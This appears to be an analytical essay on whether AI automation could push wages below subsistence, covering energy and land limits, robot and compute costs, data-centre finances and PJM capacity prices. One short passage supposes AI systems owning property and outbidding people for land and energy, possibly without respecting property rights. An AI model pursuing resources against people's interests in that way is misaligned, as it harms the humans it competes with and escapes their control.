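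Barnett's argument starts with the decline in what each worker adds to output as the workforce grows. Doubling the number of workers and machines would less than double output unless the earth were doubled too, because they would have to share the same earth. AI that can do any job is like a vast addition to the workforce, so each worker adds less. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth had the same effect on farm workers, who had to share a limited amount of good land.

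The second step concerns innovation, which has outpaced this crowding for two centuries. AI could speed it up further, and Barnett thinks wages may well keep rising for many years after machines can do every job. But innovation has physical limits. Even 1 per cent annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must eventually slow, and crowding then pushes wages down.

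The third step is that wages can fall below what a person needs to live. When all workers are human, wages below subsistence reduce the population until labour is scarce enough for wages to recover. But a machine is worth running as long as its work covers the cost of its energy. If it does a person's job on half the energy the person needs to live, the wage can fall until it buys only half of what the person needs. Barnett expects machines to need this little energy because they don't get tired or lose concentration, so they would produce more per unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than a brain.

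Machines have costs besides energy, though. A robot that costs 100,000 dollars, loses 10 per cent of its value a year and has to return 4 per cent must earn 14,000 dollars a year on top of its energy bill. If it can't, nobody builds another one, and the wage for the same work stops falling. At the same rates, a 5,000-dollar robot would have to earn only 700 dollars a year beyond its energy bill. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if machines are cheap to build as well as to run.

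Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are personal guesses, not model results, and they allow for regulations that protect workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

The first guess is hard to justify by a shortage of land or energy alone. For a wage to fall from $100 a day to $3, the number of machines would have to grow about 10^30-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case, though only 100-fold if σ = 0.5. Barnett's short-run case relies more on a shortage of ordinary capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they need. But investment eventually ends that kind of shortage, and AI could help build the equipment.

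The argument also depends on machines being very close substitutes for people. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 2 and F earns a constant 5 per cent of income. If capital grows from one unit per worker to 100, the wage rises more than fourfold, because even a slight complementarity between people and machines outweighs the effect of crowding on F.

### People and machines competing for the same resources

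Korinek and Stiglitz also find that real wages fall when production needs a scarce resource, and that its owners receive all the gains. They add that workers can lose even if production needs no such resource and wages hold steady, because rich owners of machines can outbid them for homes near the centre of a city. Workers then move further out and spend more time commuting.

In their more speculative scenario, AI systems own property and buy resources for themselves. At first the machines mostly buy things like silicon, which people have little use for, and everybody gains from trade. As the machines multiply, they also compete with people for land and energy. The human population can then fall without anyone starving, if many people decide they can't afford the space and education they would want for their children.

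Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this with a fixed factor and two kinds of workers, human and machine. Each kind needs a certain amount of output for its upkeep. Machines multiply until an additional machine would produce just enough to cover its own upkeep. If a machine can do a person's work on half the upkeep, the human wage at that point is half of what a person needs, much as Barnett predicts.

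Whether people survive on such a wage depends on who owns the fixed factor. If people own it, the rent can cover what the wage doesn't, and the economy can support more people than it could without machines. If the machines own it, the human population shrinks towards zero as machines improve. Korinek finds only two other conditions under which people avoid this outcome. One is that machines don't use any of the fixed factors that people's goods require, which seems unlikely for land and energy. The other is that machines need something only people can make, which a post-labour economy rules out.

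People who own land or energy might still sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that machines would be more patient than people and could earn more from these resources, and so could offer a higher price. They suggest limiting such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Because energy, unlike land, is used up, people would need permanent rights to a flow of it, or an income that rises with its price. All this assumes that powerful AI systems would respect property rights. If people also own the machines, they don't have to compete with them for resources, but someone without land or shares can still lose to someone who has both.

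### Comparative advantage

Many people reply that workers will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at every job. The economics blogger Noah Smith bases a hopeful case on this idea in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay from 2024 with clarifications from 2026. Suppose a unit of compute can provide 1,000 dollars' worth of medical advice in an hour, and a human doctor only 200. If the same compute could earn 2,000 dollars an hour doing electrical engineering, using it for medical advice would earn 1,000 dollars less, so the human keeps the job. Smith argues that more compute wouldn't change this, because a richer economy would also have more valuable uses for it.

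Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not enough pay to live on. Smith agrees that comparative advantage can fail, and uses horses as an example. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care. Once motor vehicles appeared, that land and time were worth more in other uses.

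According to Smith, the outcome for workers depends on whether AI's main limit is something people also need. People need energy to live, but not compute. Suppose a person needs ten units of energy a day for food, heating and everything else, and a machine can do the same day's work on two. If chips are so cheap that energy is the only real cost, the work is worth two units of energy, and the wage buys a fifth of what the person needs. But if chips are scarce and renting them for the day costs as much as 20 units of energy, the work is worth 22 units and the person can live well. This is Restrepo's wage formula with energy counted separately.

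Smith and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about which input will run short. Smith points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be making these factories expensive. That argument is fair for factories that people design and build. But if machines could build chip factories as easily as anything else, compute would be ordinary capital, and energy or land could become the limit.

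*Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), also by Smith, describes two ways to protect people. A government could redistribute income from AI so that people can afford the resources they need, or it could reserve enough natural resources for human use alone. Smith thinks that limiting the resources that go to AI makes sense in the long run, but that banning data centres now would badly damage the American economy.

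An energy reserve would help people by keeping their energy cheap and making AI more expensive to run. In the example with ten units, suppose the cap on AI makes its energy six times as expensive as people's. The machine's two units then cost as much as 12 units of people's energy, so the wage covers what a person needs even if chips are very cheap.

The output lost to the reserve would depend on σ. Suppose capital has grown 100-fold, F is energy, and a government withdraws a tenth of the energy from production. Output falls by about 0.5 per cent if σ = 1, but by about 9 per cent if σ = 0.5. The reserve therefore reduces output most when scarce energy limits production, which is also when people would need the reserve most.

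### When automation raises the rent on scarce things

Automation can make scarce things more expensive, and *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when it does, using a model with three goods. The first is an automated good, such as machine-made clothes. The second is in fixed supply, such as homes by the sea. The third is a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into clothes. All prices are in units of this resource.

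Song assumes logarithmic utility for homes and the basic resource, meaning that doubling the amount of either always adds the same satisfaction. As a result, people always divide what they spend on these two goods in the same ratio, β to γ. Total rent on homes is therefore β/γ times the amount of the resource that people consume directly. That amount is whatever remains after making clothes. If M is the total supply of the resource, X the quantity of clothes and q their price, which competition keeps equal to their cost, then M − qX remains. With p as the price of homes and S as their number,

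pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

M, β and γ don't change, so rent rises only if qX, total spending on clothes, falls. For example, if M is 100, β equals γ and people spend 60 on clothes, the rent on homes is 40. Automation then makes clothes 90 per cent cheaper. If people buy five times as many, they spend 30 on clothes and rent rises to 70. If they buy 12 times as many, they spend 72 and rent falls to 28.

Which of these happens depends on how quickly people tire of clothes. In an economy of identical people, if doubling the quantity exactly halves the value of one more item, spending on clothes doesn't change as they get cheaper, and neither does rent. If the value falls by more than half, rent rises. In Song's simulation, as productivity grows 100,000-fold, the price of the fixed good rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 when people tire of the automated good quickly, and falls from 3.8 to almost zero when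 they tire of it slowly.

The model suits housing better than energy. Making clothes uses the basic resource but no seaside land, so buying more clothes leaves people with less to spend on homes. If the automated good came from data centres that used land or energy that people also need, buying more of it could push the rent up instead.

### Why a fixed stock of compute can lose its rent

Owning something in fixed supply doesn't guarantee an income from it. Song considers a fixed stock of chips that earns a constant fraction of total spending on an automated good, say 35 per cent. If people want only a certain amount of the good and better technology keeps making it cheaper to produce, total spending on it shrinks towards zero, and so does the chip owners' income. In Song's simulation, rent on the chips falls from about 64 to 0.000004, even though the number of chips stays the same.

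A hard limit on throughput works differently. Suppose the chips can answer only a million questions a day and people want to ask more. The price has to stay high enough to limit demand to a million, so if answers become cheaper to produce, the price doesn't fall and the chip owners keep the savings. In this version of the simulation, rent rises from about 446 to 607.

How long a limit on electricity generates rent could depend on whether chips keep becoming more efficient. If a data centre can't get more than 100 megawatts but its chips do more with each watt every year, it can provide more answers each year, and its rent lasts only if demand keeps up. Once chips can't become any more efficient, the limit on electricity also caps the number of answers, and the rent can last for as long as people want more of them.

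### Income, ownership and access

Song also works out who gets to use the fixed good. Once people have bought their automated goods, a person's share of the fixed good is

(1 − δ) × share of remaining purchasing power + δ × share of the fixed good owned

where δ = β/(β + γ). When δ is one half, both kinds of ownership count equally. Somebody with 2 per cent of purchasing power and no land gets to use 1 per cent of the land. Somebody with the same purchasing power who owns 10 per cent of the land uses 6 per cent.

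It follows that redistributing land alone can make access less equal. If one person has 70 per cent of the purchasing power and 30 per cent of the land, and another has the reverse, each uses half the land. If a government then divides land ownership equally between them, the first uses 60 per cent and the second 40. When the same people are rich in both income and land, equalising land ownership reduces inequality. In Song's simulation of such a case with 200 people, it lowers the Gini coefficient of access from about 0.23 to 0.12.

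Rent from compute counts as purchasing power, so owning chips improves access to land only while chips earn rent. In the simulations, owning chips makes almost no difference to land access when the stock of chips is fixed, but a substantial difference when there is a hard limit on throughput.

Transferring money between people can also change the price of the fixed good. The price rises if the recipient would spend more of each extra dollar on it than the giver would, so transfers to poorer people don't necessarily make land cheaper.

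### How much depends on logarithmic utility

The exact formulas depend on logarithmic utility, under which the elasticity of substitution between homes and the basic resource is one. Other elasticities change the size of the result but not its direction. In the example where spending on clothes falls from 60 to 30, rent rises from 40 to 70. Rent would rise to about 122 if the elasticity were 0.5, and to only about 53 if it were 2.

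The access formula also keeps its form, but δ is no longer constant and becomes the fixed good's share of what people spend after buying automated goods. With an elasticity of 0.5, this share rises from 50 to about 64 per cent in the same example, so owning land matters more as land becomes scarcer.

Both results are less secure if tastes change with wealth. If rich people spend a larger share of their money on land than poor people do, no single δ fits everyone, and the rich use more of the land than the formula predicts. Song also leaves out any response of supply. If high rents lead to new construction, for instance, the supply of the good isn't fixed, and part of the rent is temporary.

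## Physical estimates of energy supply and the energy cost of machine work

Energy can act as the fixed factor in these models only if machines come close to using all that the Earth can supply. World energy supply was just over 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Averaged over the year, this is about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 2.3 kilowatts per person. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, which Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate from the Sun's total output and the fraction that the Earth intercepts.

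The sunlight is about 9,100 times present energy use, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it. Energy use grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025 according to the Energy Institute, and by 1.3 per cent according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. At 1.7 per cent a year, one doubling takes 41 years and 13 take more than five centuries.

Nachtrieb and Smith's equations give only about 60 years if all energy use grows by 15 per cent a year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, but AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. In their simulation, AI and other uses grow at separate rates, and solar panels still cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Both results depend on AI's electricity use continuing to grow by 15 per cent a year for most of a century.

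### How much of the sunlight an economy could use

About 30 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth reflects back into space, and most of the rest falls on the sea. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, starts from a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Advanced panels convert a quarter of this into electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Binder estimates that covering all land with panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, but this would require all land, including Greenland, to be as sunny as that site.

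Real solar farms produce far less. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could detect another civilisation's solar panels, uses an estimate of 5.4 watts per square metre of ground. At that yield, solar farms covering all the world's land would supply 804 terawatts, and covering 2.4 per cent of the land would be enough to match world energy use in 2022.

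*Global available solar energy under physical and energy return on investment constraints* (Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart, 2020) estimates a global limit of 1,098 exajoules a year, or about 35 terawatts, based on a cell-by-cell analysis of land use, sunshine, technology and the energy needed to build the equipment. This is less than twice present energy supply, but each joule would do more useful work, because the output is all electricity and the world now wastes two thirds of its energy as heat. The limits on land use are partly a choice, and a machine economy might outbid farmers for land that the estimate excludes.

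### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. They estimate the warming from a larger amount as

ΔT/T = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where T is the Earth's present temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight in space (1,360 watts per square metre). A warming of 1 °C corresponds to about 1,700 terawatts. The true figure is probably lower, because the formula leaves out the way a warmer atmosphere traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C of warming where the simulations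 gave 0.44 to 0.54.

Fusion wouldn't remove this limit. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to last 25 billion years at present rates of energy use. But about 10,000 terawatts of fusion heat would warm the Earth by 6 °C, which Balbi and Lingam consider enough to threaten a collapse of biodiversity. Nachtrieb and Smith set the heat limit at the boiling point of water, about 14 doublings of energy use away, which is far too high to be useful.

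Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected into space. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with black panels that convert all the sunlight into electricity, each watt of electricity adds 0.3 watts of heat. Panels that convert a quarter of the light need four times the area, so they add about 1.2 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A fusion or gas plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts.

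| Limit | Terawatts | Multiple of present use | Doublings | Years at 1.7% growth | Years if use doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar on available land | 35 | 2 | 0.9 | 36 | 2 |
| All land, today's solar farms | 804 | 42 | 5.4 | 220 | 11 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 1 °C | 1,700 | 89 | 6.5 | 270 | 13 |
| All land, advanced panels | 6,000 | 320 | 8.3 | 340 | 17 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 6 °C | 10,400 | 550 | 9.1 | 370 | 18 |
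| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 9,100 | 13.2 | 540 | 26 |

At today's energy efficiency, an economy 100 times the size of today's would need 1,900 terawatts. That is more than twice what solar farms like today's could supply if they covered all the world's land, and about a third of what advanced panels could supply. Energy on Earth could therefore become a fixed factor well within the range of growth that the models consider. It probably would not in an economy five or ten times the size of today's, unless most land stays off limits to solar farms.

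These limits don't determine prices or ownership. Suppose the world's land could supply 800 terawatts. If demand from people and machines were only 100 terawatts, a spare hectare of desert would earn almost no rent. If demand were 1,000, even poor sites would earn rent, and the amount would depend on what users would pay rather than go without. The physical limits are the same whether the desert belongs to a government, a company or the people who live there.

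### Energy from space

Present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's total output, some 31 more doublings than the 13 possible on Earth. By Nachtrieb and Smith's equations, energy use growing at 15 per cent a year would reach that output in about 200 years. Some 30 years later, continuing at this rate would require spreading to other stars faster than light. Steven Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain from such an expansion, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

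Beaming the power down to Earth would be subject to the waste-heat limit, because every watt would add to the heat the planet must radiate. Data centres in orbit avoid this limit by using the power where they collect it and radiating the heat into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them.

If this becomes cheap, investment can increase the energy available for computing, so energy stops being a fixed factor there. Landowners on Earth then couldn't charge data centres more than it would cost to move to orbit. Building houses or growing food would still need energy on the ground.

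### How fast solar power can reproduce itself

The most generous limit in the table is almost 5,000 times the strictest. If energy use doubled every two years, it would reach the most generous limit only 24 years after the strictest. At present growth rates, all but the strictest are centuries away. How soon energy runs short therefore depends more on how fast energy use grows than on the exact limit.

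Building power plants takes energy, which limits how fast they can multiply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even with no other limits, panels couldn't multiply faster than this payback time allows.

Binder calculates payback times for whole industries from US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others, assuming robots do the work and factories run at emergency capacity. A power sector built from today's solar panels takes 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to replace itself, including the electricity its suppliers use. On the same measure, iron and steel takes 19 days and compute takes ten days. In an economy that runs on solar power, energy is by far the slowest sector to reproduce itself, and total output can't double in less than about 17 months.

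With fossil fuels, the power sector's payback time is only a month, and the whole economy could double in about seven months. If energy were free, doubling would still take between five and six months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Solar power could become much faster to build. Binder sketches a system designed to last one year instead of 25, with panels like thin plastic sheeting that weigh about 100 grams per square metre. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, including its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. It could double in 16 days, counting the factories and the delays in building them. Nobody has built such a system, and parts of it are unproven. The batteries would return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, and one of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But even if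 generating the energy used to build the system took ten times as long as Binder estimates, it would still take well under the 1.6 years needed today.

Materials are a more serious problem than Binder suggests. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could do without caesium. By Binder's own figures, a 1,000-terawatt system needs 884 million tonnes of copper. The world's known resources are 1,500 million tonnes, so copper would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on less than a third of the land, whereas Binder expects a shortage only once panels cover most land. A system that wears out every year would also need almost perfect recycling. At 100 terawatts it contains 88 million tonnes of copper, so without recycling it would exhaust present reserves in 11 years.

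### How fast the rest of industry could double

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

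These rates assume the economy reinvests everything it produces. If people consumed half of output, doubling would take 20 months instead of 12. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a repost of a Forethought podcast with Binder, the blogger Vasco Grilo objects that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Part of this doubt is about whether machines will ever do all the work, which any discussion of a post-labour economy assumes. Even if they do, it remains an open question how much of the output their owners would reinvest.

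Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised a more specific doubt, that chip factories are too complex to multiply every year, however much investors spend. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that a chip shortage might not show up in the industry accounts because they group chips into a larger sector.

Construction time matters more when the economy grows faster. With growth of 80 per cent a year, compounded continuously, capital tied up for two years in an unfinished plant could have grown nearly fivefold elsewhere. This favours solar farms, which can start generating in small sections, over large nuclear plants.

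*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The world currently makes enough precision gears for robot joints to build about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume human workers run the factories, so production could grow faster if robots built robots.

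Ten million robots that draw a kilowatt each would use 10 gigawatts, about 0.05 per cent of the world's energy use, so in the early years the supply of gears and factories would limit the number of robots, not the total supply of energy.

GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* reports that the world added about 600 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025 and that solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours. Averaged over the year, the extra output was only 68 gigawatts, partly because panels produce nothing at night and many of the new ones began operating late in the year. According to the Energy Institute, solar output grew by about 30 per cent in 2025. At that rate it doubles in under three years, so solar power is already growing at roughly the rate Binder expects of the whole automated economy, though from a small base.

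### The energy cost of an hour of machine work

Binder puts the power draw of a robot body at about 1 kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour if electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. To do a person's job, the robot also needs computing power. A current server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and performs 3 × 10^16 operations a second. Binder's central estimate for matching a human brain is 10^15 operations a second, which would take 0.4 kilowatts at that efficiency and bring the total to 14 cents an hour. Work that needs no body would cost 4 cents an hour in electricity.

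The estimate for the brain is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and it matters as much here as it did for Restrepo's bound on the labour share. This table gives the hourly electricity cost of a robot and its computing:

| Operations per second | Power | At 2 cents per kWh | At 10 cents | At 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.4 kW | $0.03 | $0.14 | $0.70 |
| 10^16 | 5 kW | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
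| 10^17 | 41 kW | $0.82 | $4.10 | $20.50 |
| 10^18 | 401 kW | $8.02 | $40.10 | $200.50 |

At 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range Restrepo uses, a robot's electricity alone would cost more than the $30 an hour that Binder assumes for a human worker. Chips that did ten times as much computation per watt would cut the electricity cost at 10^17 operations a second from $4.10 to 50 cents an hour. At 10^15, they would save less than 4 cents an hour, because the robot's body uses most of the power.

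A human body uses about 100 watts continuously, but a full-time employee works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Each hour of work therefore takes about 0.44 kilowatt-hours of food energy, about a third of what the robot uses in the central case.

Growing food is a very inefficient way to use sunlight, however. A field that yields eight tonnes of wheat per hectare stores energy in the grain at an average rate of about 4 kilowatts, while a hectare of today's solar farms produces 54. A person living on bread alone would need about 260 square metres of wheat. The same area of solar farm would supply 1.4 kilowatts, enough to run the robot and its computing around the clock, so the robot could work more than four times as many hours a year as the person. Farming also takes fuel and fertiliser, and people need heating and transport as well as food. If land is the scarce input, machines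 could therefore undercut people even while using more energy per hour.

Barnett expects the energy needs of machines to set the long-run floor for wages, but at present the machines themselves cost much more than their electricity. Binder assumes 30,000 dollars for a mass-produced robot and 425,000 dollars for a server with its share of the data centre. Suppose both run all year, investors require a 4 per cent return, and robots lose 10 per cent of their value a year and servers 30 per cent. The robot then costs about 48 cents an hour and its computing 55 cents, compared with 14 cents for electricity. Electricity would have to rise to about 74 cents a kilowatt-hour to cost as much as the equipment. The equipment would still cost more if the estimate of the brain's computing power were higher, because each extra 10^15 operations a second adds 55 cents an hour for equipment and only 4 cents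 for electricity.

If automation cut the price of robots and servers by 90%, the equipment would cost about 10 cents an hour and electricity would become the larger expense. Electricity should get cheaper too, since automation would also make solar panels cheaper, but once good land for panels runs short, its price can't keep falling as fast as the price of robots and servers.

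## What current prices and shortages show

Equipment costs far more than electricity in today's data centres too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, models a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To put both on a yearly basis, Epoch spreads each purchase over its useful life and adds the return investors require, which brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. Epoch's inputs imply roughly this split:

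| Part of the cost | $ billion a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Networks, buildings and other up-front costs | 2.5 | 29% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and other running costs | 0.3 | 4% |

The electricity figure assumes the equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity, cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by only 7 per cent. The lifespan of the servers has a much larger effect, with the site costing about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

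Electricity looks much more important as a share of operating expenses, which leave out the cost of the servers. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* cites a Chinese computing centre where electricity makes up more than 70 per cent of operating expenses. In Epoch's model it makes up about two thirds, so the two sites are probably quite similar.

Energy's share is larger if it includes the power plants and grids that data centres need. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 report by Spencer and Singh for the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that data centres will require $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. About 20 per cent of this is for energy equipment, including generation, grid connections and backup power.

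### How a cheap input can delay everything

If the one-gigawatt site is finished but its grid connection comes a year late, the owner bears about $7.6 billion in capital costs for idle equipment. To avoid the delay, the owner could justify paying almost 14 times the normal price of electricity for that year, or about $1.15 a kilowatt-hour. The owner can reduce the loss by ordering servers later, but would still lose a year of revenue.

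This explains why American developers are planning their own gas plants. Spencer and Singh estimate that a data centre without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The extra expense makes sense if the aim is to open sooner rather than to save on electricity. But only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, and gas turbines are also scarce.

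### What is in short supply

A new data centre takes one to two years to build, but transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and a grid connection can take five to ten in many places. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting in connection queues worldwide. These include wind farms and batteries as well as data centres, and not all of them will go ahead.

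Part of the queue comes from the rules for using the grid. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects. Grids have to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity in most others. Spencer and Singh find that if data centres could cut their use of grid power for 0.1 to 1 per cent of hours (9 to 88 hours a year), existing power systems could take all the new ones expected by 2035. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and some computing could wait, but operators who rent space to other companies often don't know which computing can wait.

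Chips are also scarce, mainly because memory is. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Until then, memory output limits the world to about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year.

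The memory shortage is worldwide, so developers can't avoid it by building elsewhere. Power shortages are local, and a developer who can't get a grid connection in Virginia can try Texas. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030, which leaves most of it unaffected.

Power equipment may nevertheless stay scarce for longer than chips. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Turbine makers plan much slower growth. GE Vernova, for example, aims to raise its yearly capacity from 20 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 24 by 2028, even though worldwide turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Turbine makers had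 weak orders for a long time before the boom, and they don't want idle factories if it ends. A shortage of ordinary capital can therefore last longer than it takes to build a factory, because investors must first believe that demand will last.

### The price of scarce power

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its capacity auctions pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator. The figures for new capacity, which include upgrades to old plants, come from Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

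| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | New capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) | 2,668 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) | 774 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) | 525 |

Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72. PJM (2026) valued that auction at $16.4 billion, though buyers with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard.

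New plants and upgrades made up only 0.4 per cent of the capacity PJM bought, so nearly all the money goes to plants that already exist. Most of them were available in 2024/25 for less than a tenth of the price, so much of the increase is economic rent. Constellation, a large owner of nuclear plants, will receive about $2.24 billion for capacity that would have earned about $0.2 billion at the 2024/25 price. But some of the money may persuade owners of old plants not to close them.

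High prices would normally attract new plants and eventually end the rent. Lahvis and colleagues say this isn't happening because developers struggle to get permits, sites and turbines. They add that the auction guarantees a price for only one year, and investors don't know what the rules will be after that or how many of the planned data centres will open. Power Magazine quotes an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas who doubts that even $555 per megawatt per day would attract new gas plants, which cost about $3,000 per kilowatt to build. That price comes to about $203 per kilowatt a year, less than 7 per cent of the plant's cost, although the plant would also earn money from selling electricity.

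The auction price also reflects an expected shortage that may never arrive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, which found that forecast demand from unbuilt data centres raised prices in an earlier auction by 61 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for data centres that already existed or had firm commitments. The association represents companies that pay these prices, but Spencer and Singh also warn that the forecasts may count the same data centre several times, because developers apply for connections at more than one site.

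### Household bills

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four. It proposes a separate auction so that data centres pay for their own capacity.

The wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by 50 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $76 to $114.50 a megawatt-hour. Capacity accounted for about $13 of the increase, and the electricity itself for about $23. Much of that $23 came from January 2026, when electricity cost more than three times as much as in any month from March to June. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centres added $11 to the wholesale cost through the capacity market. This estimate excludes any effect they had on the price of electricity itself.

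Wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill. PJM (2025) expected the first capped price to add 1.5 to 5 per cent to some customers' bills. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, when the ninefold increase in the capacity price took effect. Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of the rise to capacity prices but don't calculate how much.

More demand doesn't have to mean higher prices. Between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity demand grew faster did not generally have larger price increases, according to Spencer and Singh. If a grid has spare capacity, new customers help to pay its fixed costs. However, state averages can hide higher prices near clusters of data centres, and most of this period came before the recent surge.

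Like PJM, Texas has many new data centres. In March 2026, the prices traders were agreeing for electricity to be delivered there up to 2030 were fairly flat. They evidently expected new solar farms, wind farms and batteries to keep up with demand. Long-dated contracts trade rarely, so this is weak evidence about 2030, but it suggests that the shortage in PJM has more to do with how quickly people can build there than with how much energy is available.

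### Where the money goes

Share prices suggest what investors think is scarce. Between December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, and January 2026, the American stock market rose by more than 70 per cent. Utilities outside the main data-centre regions gained only 17 per cent, and those inside them 38 per cent. Makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment gained far more, and some kinds of energy company grew by a larger percentage than AI companies. Other factors also affected these prices, such as new energy policies and the spread of electric vehicles and heating. Still, investors seem to have expected more profit from making the machines that produce and deliver electricity than from supplying electricity.

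Chips bring in much more money than either. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported that Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit in one quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion. The profit alone is about four times what PJM's latest auction will pay power plants for a whole year. It comes partly from a temporary shortage and partly from designs and software that competitors have found hard to match, which could keep Nvidia's profits high even if chips became plentiful.

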